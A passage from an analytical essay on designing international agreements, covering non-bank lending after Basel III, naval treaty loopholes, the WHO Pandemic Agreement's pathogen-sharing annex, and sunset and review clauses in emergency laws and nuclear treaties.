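Investment funds that lend as banks do, but do not have to follow Basel III's capital rules, may be the modern equivalent of the cruiser. According to the FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), non-bank financial firms held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51 per cent of the world's financial assets, while banks held 38 per cent. Non-bank assets grew by 9.4 per cent that year, twice as fast as banks' assets.

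These figures overstate the displacement. The total includes pension funds, insurers and funds that own shares, which mostly do not replace bank loans. Equity funds grew by 22.4 per cent in 2024, and more than 85 per cent of that increase came from rising share prices. From 2018 to 2023 banks grew slightly faster than non-banks, at 6.3 per cent a year compared with 5.9. Most of the shift came earlier, when non-banks' share rose from about 42 per cent in 2008 to about half in 2019. Governments were phasing in the new bank rules during that period, but very low interest rates were also pushing investors to seek better returns.

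The FSB's narrower measure counts only firms whose lending could create dangers like those of a bank, such as a sudden rush of withdrawals. It came to $76.3 trillion, or 15.4 per cent of all financial assets. This is still a measure of risk, and it doesn't show how much business left banks because of regulation.

The best evidence on causes comes from particular markets. In 2018 Greg Buchak and three colleagues studied American mortgages, where non-banks' share of new loans had nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Using a model, they attributed about 60 per cent of the growth to regulation and about 30 per cent to better technology. This estimate covers one kind of loan in one country, where lenders sell most of their mortgages on, so it would be unwise to extend it worldwide.

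Private credit, in which funds lend directly to companies, is another likely case. According to The Standard's *Watchdog flags risks in banks' growing private credit ties*, the FSB says private credit has grown since the crisis partly because of tighter bank regulation, but does not estimate how much of the growth this explains. The FSB values the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, about 1 per cent of the assets of the world's banks, while an industry association puts it at $3.5 trillion.

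Estimating h is even harder. A fund whose investors cannot withdraw for ten years may be a safer lender than a bank, because nobody can start a run on it. Many private credit funds work this way and borrow little themselves. But ordinary investors' share of the money in private credit has risen from almost nothing to about 13 per cent in a decade, and they often invest through funds that allow periodic withdrawals. In spring 2026 KKR, Apollo, BlackRock and Blue Owl all limited withdrawals by such investors.

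March 2020 showed how harmful non-banks can be. As COVID-19 spread, companies and investors rushed to get cash. Within two weeks, investors withdrew about 30 per cent of the money in one type of American money market fund, which holds short-term corporate debt. Hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to buy US government bonds had to sell them, and so did other funds and foreign central banks. Bond prices fell sharply, although they usually rise in a panic. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of the bonds within about a month and set up emergency lending to support the money market funds.

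The Group of Thirty (2026), a body of senior financiers and former central bankers, lists March 2020 among several episodes in which trouble at non-banks led to large central bank interventions. Displacement was probably only part of the reason. The pandemic was a very large shock, and money market funds had also needed a government rescue in 2008, before the reforms. The new bank rules may have contributed in another way, since capital requirements discouraged banks from buying the bonds that others were selling. On 1 April the Federal Reserve temporarily relaxed one of those requirements.

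Banks fared much better in March 2020 than in 2008. In April 2026, the International Monetary Fund described banks as a source of stability and leveraged funds as the weakest link, according to ECO's *FMI pede vigilância sobre a ‘banca sombra’ enquanto há tempo* (2026). The reforms therefore seem to have reduced the total danger, although central bank support makes it hard to know how much damage non-banks would have done without it.

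### What the negotiators foresaw

It matters whether negotiators knew that an activity would move, because more time can help only with what they missed. The record in these cases is roughly as follows:

| Rule | Where the activity went | Did negotiators expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Underground tests | Yes, they allowed it on purpose |
| Limits on battleships, 1922 | More cruisers | Yes, but they could not agree on a cap |
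| 10,000-ton limit on cruisers, 1922 | Cruisers built up to the limit | Apparently not |
| Limits on aircraft carriers above 10,000 tons, 1922 | A smaller Japanese carrier | Apparently not |
| Limits on heavy cruisers, 1930 | Large light cruisers | Largely, since they capped the total |
| Stricter bank capital rules, 2010 | Lending by other firms | Yes in general, but not the growth of private credit |

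Negotiators expected the most important shifts, but they left the activity uncovered because a government refused to include it or because they thought the substitute was less harmful. When G20 leaders endorsed Basel III in November 2010, they could see that some lending might move to "shadow banking", and they asked the FSB for proposals on it that same month.

Agreements negotiated more slowly do not clearly suffer less from this problem. Negotiators failed to settle the cruiser dispute in 1921 and failed again in 1927, after five more years to consider it. The London treaty followed eight years of experience with treaty cruisers, and navies still found a substitute within a few years. Another week in Washington might have produced a better definition of an aircraft carrier. More time is less likely to have helped the FSB with private credit, because that market was still small when the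 FSB designed its narrow measure. A long negotiation can also give the people a rule will restrict more time to prepare their response.

### Rules that follow the activity

Negotiators can make it harder for a regulated activity to move elsewhere if they define what a rule covers by its purpose or effect instead of its size or legal form. The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, and in 1929 Japan began building a carrier designed to be about 8,000 tons. The London treaty closed this loophole by covering any surface warship designed specifically to carry aircraft, whatever its size.

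The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer goes further and weights each chemical by how much damage it does. If a manufacturer switches to a chemical a tenth as harmful, each ton uses up only a tenth as much of the national limit. In effect, this builds h into the rule. But the weighting worked only for the harm the negotiators chose to measure. Some replacement chemicals did not damage the ozone layer but were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not add them to the treaty until 2016.

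Effects are often harder to measure than size. The 1963 treaty's rule on radioactive debris regulated an effect, but without an agreed minimum amount, the two sides argued over it for years. Tonnage was a crude measure, but inspectors and shipbuilders could understand it. Proposals to regulate AI by the computing power used in training have a similar appeal.

Watching the likely substitutes from the start also helps. The Washington treaty made governments report the size and construction dates of new capital ships and carriers, but not of cruisers. The London treaty extended this duty to most other warships. The FSB has monitored non-banks every year since 2011, and it groups them by what they do, so a new kind of firm cannot escape monitoring by using a new name. But most private credit funds fall outside its narrow measure, and national authorities could identify only about $0.5 trillion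 of private credit in their own data. Wood (2026), in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots*, reports that data-sharing rules are also hampering attempts to deal with threats in government bond markets.

Monitoring has limited use unless someone can act on the results. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology, but the parties could change the text only by agreement. American regulators have had a stronger power since 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act let a council of officials place individual non-bank firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council chose four firms, including AIG. One, the insurer MetLife, won its release in court, and the council had released the other three by October 2018.

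Regulators are again interested in wider coverage. American Banker's *Global nonbank sector surged in 2024* reports that American officials are looking for ways to bring non-banks into bank regulation. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls for rules on non-banks that take account of the stability of the whole financial system. The American council's history suggests that a power to extend coverage may not be enough if officials have to overcome opposition every time they use it. An agreement could instead extend its rules automatically when a substitute passes a set size, and require officials to explain any exception.

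## Does taking longer produce a better text? The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Negotiators agreed on the nuclear test ban in ten days and on the two Chernobyl conventions in less than four weeks. WHO members spent more than three years on the Pandemic Agreement and still left out the rules that many of them cared about most. The extra time helped them reach agreement, but it doesn't seem to have made the text stronger, since several important provisions became weaker as the talks went on.

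### From December 2021 to May 2027

The World Health Assembly opened the talks in December 2021 and asked for a finished text by May 2024, but negotiators missed that deadline. According to a draft that WHO published at the time, they were working on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a country could hold up the whole text over a single article. The Assembly gave them up to another year, as UN News' *At World Health Assembly, countries agree on efforts to boost pandemic preparedness* (2024) reports.

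Negotiators finished in April 2025, after giving up that principle for the hardest subject, the exchange of dangerous pathogens for the medical products developed from them. They put the main terms in Article 12 and left the details to an annex due in May 2026. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes a final week of night sessions, the last of which ran more than 24 hours. The last dispute was over whether governments could force companies to share manufacturing know-how. Negotiators resolved it with a footnote explaining that "as mutually agreed" meant willingly. Even in this slow negotiation, tired delegates settled some of the most contentious articles in a few days.

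A new working group began on the annex in July 2025. It had a draft to discuss by November, according to WHO's *Report of the meeting*, but its talks ended on 1 May 2026 without agreement, and the Assembly extended them by up to a year. On 13 November 2026, after a ninth round, member states repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Boursorama reports that they will meet again in January, February and March.

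The 60 ratifications will take time too. In May 2026, Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent review of the response to COVID-19, thought the agreement could be two to three years from taking effect, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026).

### Why no country can sign yet

Under Article 31 of the agreement (WHO, 2025), countries cannot sign until the annex is adopted. This condition makes sense given the mistrust between rich and poor countries. In *Trade-Offs in the International Legal Regime*, Eccleston-Turner, Burci and Wenham (2026) explain that rich countries mainly wanted better surveillance and prevention of new diseases, while poorer countries wanted a binding commitment to share vaccines fairly. The main text covers surveillance and prevention, but the vaccine commitment depends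 on the annex. If countries could ratify the main text alone, rich ones would get much of what they wanted and have less reason to compromise on the rest.

The condition also delays the rest of the agreement, including a network for moving medical supplies and duties to watch for diseases that spread from animals to people. The Assembly has asked governments to apply the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic begins before it takes effect.

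### Vaccines in exchange for pathogens

Under Article 12, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to offer the WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it was producing against the pathogen. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and sell the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices.

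This rule could have made a large difference during COVID-19. By mid-2021 people had received about 3 billion doses of vaccine, only 0.5 per cent of them in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had shipped about 90 million doses. If every manufacturer had taken part, the WHO would have received a fifth of the 3 billion, or 600 million.

The rest of the agreement would have changed much less. Under it, governments must "consider" reserving part of their vaccine purchases for other countries and "should avoid" unnecessarily large national stockpiles. Rich governments could have followed both provisions in 2021 and still bought most of the early doses. The part that negotiators deferred would probably do the most to change what happens in the next pandemic.

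### Who has to sign a contract?

Drug companies are not parties to treaties, so the WHO would need a contract with each one. Many developing countries want to require companies to sign before using pathogen samples or sequences. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025. Negotiators disagree about whether the annex should include complete contracts or set only minimum terms and leave the WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. Namibia's delegate warned against an annex that made sharing pathogens compulsory and sharing benefits optional.

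The European Union wants a system that encourages research and that companies will join. Eccleston-Turner and colleagues describe rich countries as protective of their drug industries and opposed to new limits on patents. The main international association of research-based drug companies offered in its 2022 Berlin Declaration to reserve part of its members' production for vulnerable people in poorer countries. But the industry prefers voluntary commitments and has argued that access to pathogens should not depend on negotiating benefits.

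The WHO may get fewer vaccines from strict contracts than from looser ones if the strict terms drive companies away. In a hypothetical case, if contracts required 20 per cent of production but the companies that signed made only 40 per cent of the world's vaccines, the WHO would get 8 per cent of all doses. It would get 9 per cent if contracts required only 10 per cent but the companies that signed made 90 per cent of the world's vaccines. Companies would have much less freedom to refuse strict terms, however, if they couldn't get the pathogen any other way.

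### Anonymous access to sequences

Genetic sequences make it hard to require companies to sign a contract. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a sequence that scientists in China had posted online in January 2020, so it did not need a sample of the virus to start. GenBank, a public database run by the US government, lets people download sequences without giving their names. If the sequence of the next pandemic virus appears there, a company could develop a vaccine without signing anything, and the WHO might be unable to prove where the company got the data.

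Developing countries therefore want to know who uses the sequences. Many scientists and rich governments worry that registration and contracts would slow research in the first days of an outbreak. Article 12 requires negotiators to address both "traceability measures and open access to data", but does not specify how to reconcile them.

The Africa Group has proposed that countries or regions keep control of samples and data. Cullinan (2026) explains in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that a manufacturer would have to accept the country's or region's access terms and also sign a contract with the WHO. The European Union's proposal also includes existing databases and binding contracts, but it differs on where the data should be held and when a company's obligations begin. Pakistan's delegate responded to the argument that companies can find sequences anyway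 by saying that countries will share quickly only "when they can see what comes back".

In September 2026 negotiators seemed to agree on attaching a permanent identifier to each sample and sequence. The identifier would help to show where a sequence came from, but it would not record who had downloaded it. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, suggests that governments enforce the sharing of benefits when a company patents, registers or sells a product, an approach based on a recent treaty on marine life in the high seas. It would then matter less who had downloaded a sequence, although governments would still need to establish which products had used it.

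The WHO's members had faced a similar dispute before. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it feared it could not afford the resulting vaccines, and in 2011 the Assembly adopted a system for influenza in which companies sign contracts with the WHO. That system was designed mainly for physical samples, so, like the 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents, it was a useful model but did not quite fit the new problem.

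### What counts as a dangerous pathogen

The annex also has to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". According to Ramakrishnan, negotiators provisionally agreed in September to combine a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones, but they had not yet discussed either. Most developed countries wanted the definition to be open-ended. Many developing countries wanted it to cover only the pathogens on the list and those that met the criteria, so that they would know exactly what they had to share.

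The difference matters because the 20 per cent target applies only in a pandemic emergency. An Ebola outbreak can be an international emergency without being a pandemic, and in such cases the agreement calls only for the annex to include "options" on access to products. Some developed countries wanted to receive pathogens from smaller emergencies without committing to share products during them. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that such countries would not accept a duty to share pathogens on those terms.

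Countries also disagree about when laboratories should notify the WHO of such a pathogen. Many, most of them developed, want notification within 24 hours of identifying it. Others want to assess the risk first, because researchers might find a new virus in a remote place where it threatens nobody. Negotiators had much the same argument after Chernobyl.

### Amending an existing treaty was faster

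While negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, WHO members also amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks and the WHO declares emergencies. These talks took about two years, according to Think Global Health, and succeeded at the same Assembly that postponed the Pandemic Agreement.

| | Amended health regulations | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
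| Adopted | 1 June 2024 | 20 May 2025 |
| How a country becomes bound | Automatically, unless it objects in time | By ratifying |
| Condition for taking effect | End of a fixed waiting period | Adoption of the annex, then 60 ratifications |
| In force | 19 September 2025 | Not yet |

The amendments created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", along with a committee to help countries carry out the rules and a mechanism to coordinate funding. The Pandemic Agreement relies on the same alert and funding mechanism. According to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), the regulations have 196 parties. The amendments do not bind all of them, because the United States and some other countries rejected the changes.

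The legal procedure explains much of the difference in speed after adoption. Governments were bound by the amended regulations unless they acted to reject them, but they must act to join the Pandemic Agreement. The amendments were also easier to accept because they did not require drug companies to give up a fixed share of their production. The *International Health Regulations (2005)* page of Bahrain's Ministry of Health describes the amendments' aims as better preparedness, information sharing and cooperation. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, says that the amendments gave the WHO no new powers and that the real challenge is to build the capacity to carry them out.

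The comparison suggests that negotiators should look for an existing treaty to amend before starting a new one, at least for the less disputed parts of a problem. Governments could not have expected the same result from putting Article 12 into the regulations, because more of them might have objected and companies would still have needed contracts.

### The text got weaker

Over three years of negotiation, each side had time to remove much of what it disliked. The European Union wanted detailed duties to prevent diseases from spreading from animals to people. Developing countries objected that the monitoring would be expensive, that they had no firm promise of money for it, and that food safety standards could become barriers to their exports. They accepted much weaker duties at the very end. Eccleston-Turner and colleagues report that negotiators also removed or diluted many of the provisions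 meant to help poorer countries.

The checks on compliance are mild. Countries will report on themselves, and a committee will make non-binding recommendations in a "non-punitive" way. Two countries in a dispute can go to arbitration only if both agree. The rules for amending the agreement are stronger, since three quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment if there is no consensus. But an amendment binds only the countries that accept it, so rich countries could decline one that required more from their companies.

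The length of the talks may not be to blame for all of this, since a text written in six months might have been just as weak or might never have won enough support. But the extra time gave governments more chances to object as well as to solve problems, and the distrust left by the pandemic did not go away.

### Did deferring the annex help?

Deferring the hardest part probably saved the agreement in 2025. Negotiators had failed a year earlier when they insisted on settling everything together. But by then the United States had also left the talks, and cuts to health funding had made cooperation seem more urgent. Greenup and Morich report that some observers thought both changes had made delegations more constructive. Deferral also let governments record the 20 per cent target in the main text, so annex negotiators do not have to start from nothing.

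Settling the rest of the agreement first may have made the annex harder to finish, though. In a single negotiation, a country can give way on one subject in return for something on another. Developing countries had used the prevention articles to bargain for better terms on vaccines, but those articles were settled in April 2025. According to Eccleston-Turner and colleagues, Article 12 had by then become the main remaining hope for fairness in the agreement, which made countries less willing to compromise on it. Governments also already had a success to celebrate, and the leaders who met at the United Nations in September 2026 set no new deadline. The draft in the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026) only looks forward to "a timely conclusion".

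But most of the pressure to reach an agreement had gone before negotiators deferred any issue. The WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, a year before the first deadline, so the policy window may already have been closing. Negotiators had also failed for three years to settle the exchange of pathogens for vaccines while the whole agreement depended on it. A few more months in 2025 would probably not have been enough to settle it.

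The decision to block signature is more questionable than the decision to defer. Governments could join the first ozone convention before the Montreal Protocol was finished, but they cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until every part of it is complete. Blocking signature puts pressure on rich countries only if they badly want the main text. They may not, because its prevention duties are weak and the amended health regulations already cover some of what they wanted. Anyone who leaves the annexes of a draft AI treaty open will also have to decide whether countries can sign before the annexes are finished.

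### Losing momentum or taking care

Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador for global health, co-chaired the last stage of the main negotiations. In September 2026 she said negotiating for too long was "quite risky" because the talks would lose the diplomats and health experts who had been there from the beginning, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). She would rather have a less ambitious agreement that governments can build on than none. In November she returned to co-chair the annex talks.

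Long talks are especially hard on small delegations. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, says that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while African countries might have only one or two. If one leaves, a country may lose half or all of its knowledge of the talks. African countries partly made up for this by negotiating as a group.

Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, so the delegations that told him they saw no reason to rush may not be typical. But they also have a serious argument. If rich countries can refuse later amendments, poorer ones have good reason to get the annex right the first time. South Africa's delegate told the Assembly in May that a hollow annex would be worse than none because it "locks in failure".

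A rough calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose a pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of beginning each year. If the talks are certain to succeed eventually, another year is worth taking as long as it makes the annex just over 2 per cent more effective. But suppose each extra year also brings a 10 per cent chance that the talks collapse. The annex would then have to become about 13 per cent more effective to justify the delay, since 0.98 × 0.90 × 1.13 is roughly 1. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the danger of collapse, which worries Amprou, matters more than the chance of a pandemic during any one year of delay.

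It is hard to tell whether the extra time is improving the annex. Negotiators reported significant progress in November 2026 on sharing both pathogens and benefits. But the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, also reported "real progress" on 1 May, the day WHO (2026) announced that the working group needed more time. Delegates described the September talks as calm and pleasant, which may mean that trust is growing or that the hard bargaining has not started. In 2025, they made their most difficult compromises only in the last few days.

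## Do expiry and review clauses repair hasty texts?

Governments that act before they understand a problem can at least set a date to review the text. One way is a sunset clause, which ends a law or agreement on a set date unless its supporters win a new vote. Sunset clauses have helped correct some emergency laws. They are riskier in arms control, because rival governments may fail to agree a second time.

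### What happens if nobody acts

An ordinary law stays in force until its opponents gather enough votes to repeal it. Under a sunset clause, supporters have to gather the votes to renew it, and by then everyone should know more about how the law works. The difference matters most in a deadlocked legislature, where an ordinary law survives and a law with a sunset clause expires.

Other clauses also make a text easier to change or leave, but they have different effects if the parties do nothing:

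| Clause | What it does | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | Ends the text on a set date | The text ends | New START nuclear treaty, 2010 |
| Review | Makes the parties re-examine the text | The text continues | Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences |
| Renegotiation | Makes the parties discuss new terms for the next period | Old terms continue or lapse, depending on the text | Kyoto Protocol emissions targets |
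| Amendment | Sets out how to change the text | The text continues | Montreal Protocol |
| Withdrawal | Lets one party leave | Every party stays bound | 1963 test ban |

The legal scholar Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares such clauses to insurance policies. Governments are more willing to sign a treaty, and to accept demanding terms, if they can get out of a bad bargain. But if leaving is too easy, each government fears that the others will leave and puts fewer resources into complying. In a random sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60 per cent had a withdrawal clause, including almost all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements.

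### Romano and Levin's case for expiry dates

In *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021), Romano and the ecologist Simon Levin argue for sunset clauses. They start from Romano's iron law and expect any crisis law to contain some provisions that are unsuitable or have effects nobody could have known in advance. They want the law and the regulations under it to end after a fixed time unless Congress re-enacts them, preferably with improvements. They compare this to evolution, in which mutation and recombination alter what already exists. The comparison slightly overstates how well legislatures remove bad laws, since a badly adapted law can survive for as long as enough members vote to renew it.

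Romano does not think a date is enough by itself. According to The Regulatory Review, she also wants criteria in the law for judging it, a panel of independent experts to assess it, and a timetable for the panel's report and Congress's response. She would let regulators exempt some banks from a rule for a trial period, so that the panel could compare them with banks still subject to it.

Coffee objects that financial firms would capture the process. Romano replies that firms often disagree with one another, that pension funds and unions lobby too, and that a public review would expose any favours regulators had done. She also thinks the losing side would lobby less hard over the original rules if it knew there would be a second vote.

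The timing of the second vote is a bigger problem for her. If Coffee is right that the public loses interest a few years after a crash, a sunset clause would schedule the vote for when the industry is strongest. A five-year clause in the Dodd-Frank Act would have run out in July 2015, when Republicans, nearly all of whom had opposed the Act, controlled both houses of Congress and could have ended it by doing nothing. When Congress revised the Act three years later, it made much narrower changes.

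Romano also suggests that if regulators have not finished a rule by the sunset date, legislators could postpone the review or take the delay as a sign that the rule was a bad idea. But she blames lobbying for much of the delay in carrying out Dodd-Frank. Firms could therefore lobby to delay a rule and then cite the delay as a reason to drop it.

Making a law temporary may not win over its opponents, although supporters of sunset clauses sometimes also claim this benefit. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested the claim on 1,639 American adults. Each person read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on health care for poor people, with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Some versions had no expiry date, some ended in 2025, and some would end depending on an evaluation. The expiry provisions did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept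 conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators bargaining after an attack may behave differently from members of the public reading about health policy, so the study is only a warning against assuming that opponents will be won over.

### How long should an agreement last?

Studies disagree about whether most international agreements have end dates. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, describes a random sample in which most did, including more than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) write in *Checking for Updates* that most have none. The difference may arise because Laurens and colleagues study treaties with at least three parties, while Helfer notes that most treaties in a random sample like Koremenos's have only two.

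Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, finds that governments limit an agreement's term more often when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more, and less often when a limited term has greater drawbacks. In negotiating the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African countries expected their harvests to grow. The two sides could agree on quotas because they knew they would renegotiate them. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that governments also consider existing treaties and institutions.

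Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, asks how long the commitments in a climate agreement should last. The less governments know about the future, the shorter the period should be, because they will want to change their targets as they learn. But short periods discourage investment. A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more in the next round. Countries that foresee this build less. In Harstad's model, this "hold-up problem" can be so severe that short agreements leave everyone worse off than no agreement.

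A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows the trade-off. Suppose each renegotiation costs F, including the investment that countries put off beforehand, and that the yearly harm from outdated terms starts at zero and grows by a each year. If the terms last T years, the average cost per year is

F/T + aT/2.

Suppose renegotiating an agreement imposes a fixed burden F, and the yearly harm from outdated terms grows by a each year. The average yearly burden of an agreement that lasts T years is then F/T + aT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2F/a). With F = 50 and a = 1, the best length is ten years. If the terms go out of date four times as fast, it falls to five. Governments learn fastest just after a crisis, so a first agreement should probably have a short term and its successors longer ones.

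Harstad finds it better to keep the old terms in force as the default while the parties negotiate new ones than to let commitments simply expire. Countries can then use what they have learned, and those that have invested will bargain from a stronger position because they can live with the old limits. The default should be stricter than the parties expect to need, since they can relax it later. This works only if governments obey a default they dislike. Harstad also assumes that countries are identical, which is a poor description of most rivals.

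### Emergency laws with end dates

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. After two short extensions, a law of March 2006 made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new end date. One of those two allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones, and the other, section 215, let investigators demand business records.

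Congress renewed section 215 several times without much difficulty, most importantly in 2011. But few members of the public, and not all members of Congress, knew that the National Security Agency was using the section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this in June 2013. In January 2014 an independent government board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

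The next expiry date, 1 June 2015, let critics block renewal without assembling a majority for repeal. Congress let the powers lapse for a day, then restored them with a ban on bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, and an attempt to restore them failed that May, when President Trump threatened a veto and the two houses could not agree on a bill. Investigators could still use the powers in cases begun before the lapse, but for new cases the law on business records returned to its narrower pre-2001 form.

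The end date on section 215 therefore did some good, but only after 14 years and a leak, because legislators cannot learn from experience that the government keeps secret. The Act also made it much easier for the FBI to demand customer records from phone companies and banks by "national security letter", and that change had no end date. An audit in 2007 found serious misuse. Congress had ordered the audit in the 2006 renewal law, so debating the temporary powers helped expose a problem with a permanent one.

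Britain passed its Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act even faster. In April 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU law that made phone and internet companies keep customers' data. The government announced a replacement on 10 July, and it became law a week later. Parliament set it to expire at the end of 2016 and ordered a review by the independent lawyer who monitors Britain's terrorism laws. He reported in June 2015 and recommended a new law covering the whole subject. The following month the High Court ruled that part of the Act was unlawful, because it allowed access to the data without independent approval and in cases that did not involve serious crime.

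The Investigatory Powers Act replaced the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 in 2016, after months of parliamentary scrutiny. The process was close to what Romano recommends, with a fixed expiry date, a review by an outside expert and a proper second debate. Yet the new law repeated the faults the High Court had identified in the old one, and ministers changed it only after losing another case in 2018. They had heard the objection and wanted the powers anyway, as ministers had with detention in 2001.

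Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week that March. Most of its temporary powers were set to expire after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. In the first vote, that September, members had 90 minutes to debate and could only keep or end all the powers together. They voted 330 to 24 to keep them. The votes also didn't cover most of what people objected to, because ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under a public health law of 1984. Prosecutors' own checks revealed more than the votes did, finding that every first-year charge they reviewed under the Act's powers over potentially infectious people was wrong. The two-year limit did work, and most of the powers ended in March 2022.

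The law Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks suggests what can happen without an end date. It authorised the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. Presidents of both parties have since used it to justify operations in countries such as Somalia and Syria, some of them against Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001. A sunset clause might have led only to routine renewals, but legislators would at least have had to say which groups they had in mind. Repeal is slow even when a law's purpose has gone. Congress authorised war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2002 and did not repeal that authorisation until December 2025.

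### Nuclear treaties with end dates

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 originally had a limited term. *Networked Nonproliferation* reports that the first American and Soviet drafts had no end date and that America's European allies insisted on one because they worried about their security and their economies. American officials had hoped that regular review conferences would satisfy the doubters. The final text required the parties to meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

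*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to illustrate a theory of renegotiation. Governments may not know how an agreement will divide the gains between them, but they learn this from experience. A limited first term lets them join without accepting a bad division permanently. The treaty had more than 170 parties by May 1995, when they extended it indefinitely without a vote.

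The 1995 decision to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent took a bargaining tool away from the countries without nuclear weapons. They had used the deadline for extending it to get promises, including a full test ban by 1996 and talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. Governments adopted the test ban on time, but it is still not in force, and the talks on nuclear material never properly started. The parties still met about every five years, but the conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Without the threat of expiry, the reviews gave the nuclear powers little reason to make concessions.

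New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a much worse ending. It took effect in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Its initial term was ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The first Trump administration held out for a broader deal, and the two governments extended New START only two days before it was due to expire in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments had signed nothing by then.

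New START's expiry date did not cause the quarrel between the United States and Russia, and inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. But the date let the treaty end without either president having to announce a withdrawal. A treaty with no end date might have kept its limits legally in force through a bad period, with inspections resuming later. The expiry of the first START treaty in December 2009 had a better result, because the approaching deadline gave the two countries a reason to negotiate New START, although they then went 14 months without treaty inspections.

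Requiring repeated renewal also puts a treaty at risk. A treaty with an 80 per cent chance of renewal every five years has only about a 51 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, because it must be renewed three times.

A known end date can also tempt a country to wait out the agreement, which was the main complaint about the limits in the Iran deal. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a country that expects to be stronger later has the most to gain from a treaty that is short or easy to leave. Its rivals will know this and may prepare for the treaty's end while it is still in force.

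### How often governments revise treaties

A text can also improve without an end date. Laurens and colleagues followed 371 environmental treaties signed between 1945 and 2015 and counted formal changes, such as amendments and protocols. By the end of 2015 governments had changed 38 per cent of the treaties at least once. Among those left unchanged is the 1977 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon, which governments have never amended although the technology has advanced.

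Laurens and colleagues then estimated what makes a change more likely at any given time:

- Treaties that many original signatories had failed to ratify changed more often. By their main estimate, every extra ten percentage points of missing ratifications raised the rate of change by roughly 40 per cent.
- Treaties that attracted new members also changed more often.
- Specific rules for amending or adding to the text roughly doubled the rate.
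- Regular meetings of the parties seemed to help, but the result became statistically significant only when the researchers removed extreme cases or analysed protocols and amendments separately.
- Committees of scientists or other outsiders did not make change more likely.

The first result fits the history of the Montreal Protocol. China and India at first refused to ratify it because it offered developing countries too little help. In 1990 the parties added a fund, and both countries then joined.

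The study measures how often governments change a treaty, and a change is not always an improvement. Negotiators who expect to revise a text may be more likely to write amendment rules, so the rules may not fully explain the revisions. Still, the figure of 38 per cent is a reason for caution about r, the chance of repair in the earlier comparison between signing and waiting. Governments that sign a poor text expecting to fix it are often too optimistic, particularly if the text has neither an amendment procedure nor regular meetings.

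### When an end date helps

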